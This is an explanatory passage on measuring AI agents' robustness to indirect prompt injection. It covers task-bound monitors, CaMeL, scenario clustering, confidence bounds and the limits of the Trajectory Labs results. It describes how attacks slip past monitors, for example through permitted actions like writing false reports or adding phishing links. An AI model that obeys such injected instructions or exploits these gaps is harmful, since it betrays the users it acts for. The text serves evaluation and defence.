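The strictest monitor also let some attacks through with real models. Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open models in 156 attack episodes each. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. For the larger model, marking outside text and screening it with a detector gave an attack success rate of 0%. If all 156 episodes were independent, the upper bound on that rate would be 1.9%. But the episodes used only 13 tasks, and counting tasks instead of episodes raises the bound to 21%. The attacks were also fixed in advance, which favours a detector.

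The argument for the monitor is that it limits the worst case. In simulations with a model that always obeyed the attacker, the task-bound monitor prevented every severe action. Attacks still succeeded in 23% of episodes, but only through actions the user's task permitted, such as writing a false report or adding a phishing link to a legitimate email. The guarantee assumes that the monitor, its rules and the tools work correctly, and it does not cover hidden channels for sending data.

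These limits can also make an agent less useful. Aljumaily and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that uses only the user's request to set limits on what an agent may do and enforces them on its tools. An agent using CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. For an assistant that handles a company's email, losing seven percentage points may be a good trade. Someone who only wants summaries of public web pages might reasonably choose the undefended agent.

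### Comparing two systems

A buyer often wants to know which of two systems is safer, and a test can sometimes show this even if it gives a poor estimate of either system's true probability of failure. Both systems have to face the same attacks in the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, so that an unusually easy set of scenarios affects both.

To allow for clustering, the tester can count the scenarios in which an attack broke one system but not the other. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, either one would be equally likely to be the one broken in each of these scenarios. In the Trajectory Labs test, Opus 5 in auto mode never failed. The 137 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access must have come from at least 14 scenarios, because each scenario had only ten runs. If the systems were equally vulnerable, the chance that Sol would be the one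 broken in all 14 is 1 in 2^14, or about one in 16,000, so the difference is clearly real for the tested scenarios.

The comparison with Auto-review is less certain. Its 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, which would give a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Ten scenarios would give about 0.1%. Publishing the number of broken scenarios would resolve this uncertainty.

Even the stronger result compares only particular versions under particular attacks. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, which should have made them more dangerous for Claude than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models against the kinds of attack that worked on the older one. A fairer test would optimise new attacks against each system with equal effort. Anthropic also notes that the results could change with the new version of Auto-review, which OpenAI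 released shortly before Anthropic published them.

The same test doesn't show that auto mode made the Claude models safer against injections. Without auto mode, two of 2,160 attempts appear to have succeeded, and with it none did. If auto mode had no effect, both successes would still have been in the group without it a quarter of the time. The models themselves resisted so many attacks that the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. Apollo's attacks and the study with the testers are much better evidence that auto mode helps.

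Comparing percentages from different tests is worse still. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported that indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own evaluation. Trajectory Labs measured 19.03% for the same model with full access. The rates differ about fivefold because the two tests used different attacks, scenarios and software around the model. For the same reason, comparing Anthropic's 0% with OpenAI's 97.13% doesn't show how much safer one company's model is.

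Successive models from one developer are easier to compare, but only if the test stays the same. The success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. With independent attempts, OpenAI would need about 3,000 per model for a difference of this size to be statistically significant. For the smaller Luna models, the rate rose from 2.94% to 4.20%. GPT-6 Luna may be more vulnerable than its predecessor, or GPT-Red may have become a better attacker between the two tests. If GPT-Red improved, the fall for Sol understates that model's progress.

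A result may also no longer hold once the system changes. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the successor that OpenAI documented in November, about six weeks after the GPT-6 Sol figures. During development, OpenAI saw the new model's resistance to jailbreaks get worse and adjusted the model in response. Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, but this case shows that a newer model does not automatically keep its predecessor's robustness.

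### A claim the data support

The Trajectory Labs test supports a fairly precise claim about one system. Written out in full, it would be:

Trajectory Labs scored 720 indirect prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code v2.1.205 with auto mode, and recorded no successes. The attempts covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts per scenario. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to Opus 5. With the scenario as the independent unit, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar scenarios with a recorded success within ten attempts is 0 to 4.1%.

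The sentence is limited to "recorded success" because Anthropic's post doesn't describe the judge. If the judge detected only 90% of real successes, the upper limit would rise to about 4.5%. A developer could remove this uncertainty by stating how the judge works and how many known successes it detected. The phrase "similar scenarios" also needs an explanation of how Trajectory Labs chose the 72 scenarios, because a confidence interval for a wider group assumes that those 72 resemble a random sample from it.

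A full report would give the number of attempts and successes for each scenario, so that readers could calculate a bound with a different unit or compare two systems scenario by scenario. It would also state whether the test was the first on this version or followed earlier rounds of failures and fixes. Evaluators can report all of this without publishing the attacks.

The same 720 attempts do not support several claims that sound similar:

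| Claim | Why the data do not support it |
|---|---|
| Auto mode stops prompt injection. | Attacks could succeed in up to 4.1% of similar scenarios, and in any number of different ones. |
| Each attempt has less than a 0.42% chance of success. | This treats ten runs of one scenario as independent. |
| An attacker who studies auto mode will fail. | The attackers had optimised their texts against an older model. |
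| Claude Code is equally safe with Anthropic's browser extension. | Trajectory Labs used its own browser integration and did not test the extension. |
| Fewer than one real injection in 24 will succeed. | Nobody drew the scenarios from the attacks that users meet. |
| The next version will be at least as safe. | Every attempt was against the versions available on 17 July 2026. |
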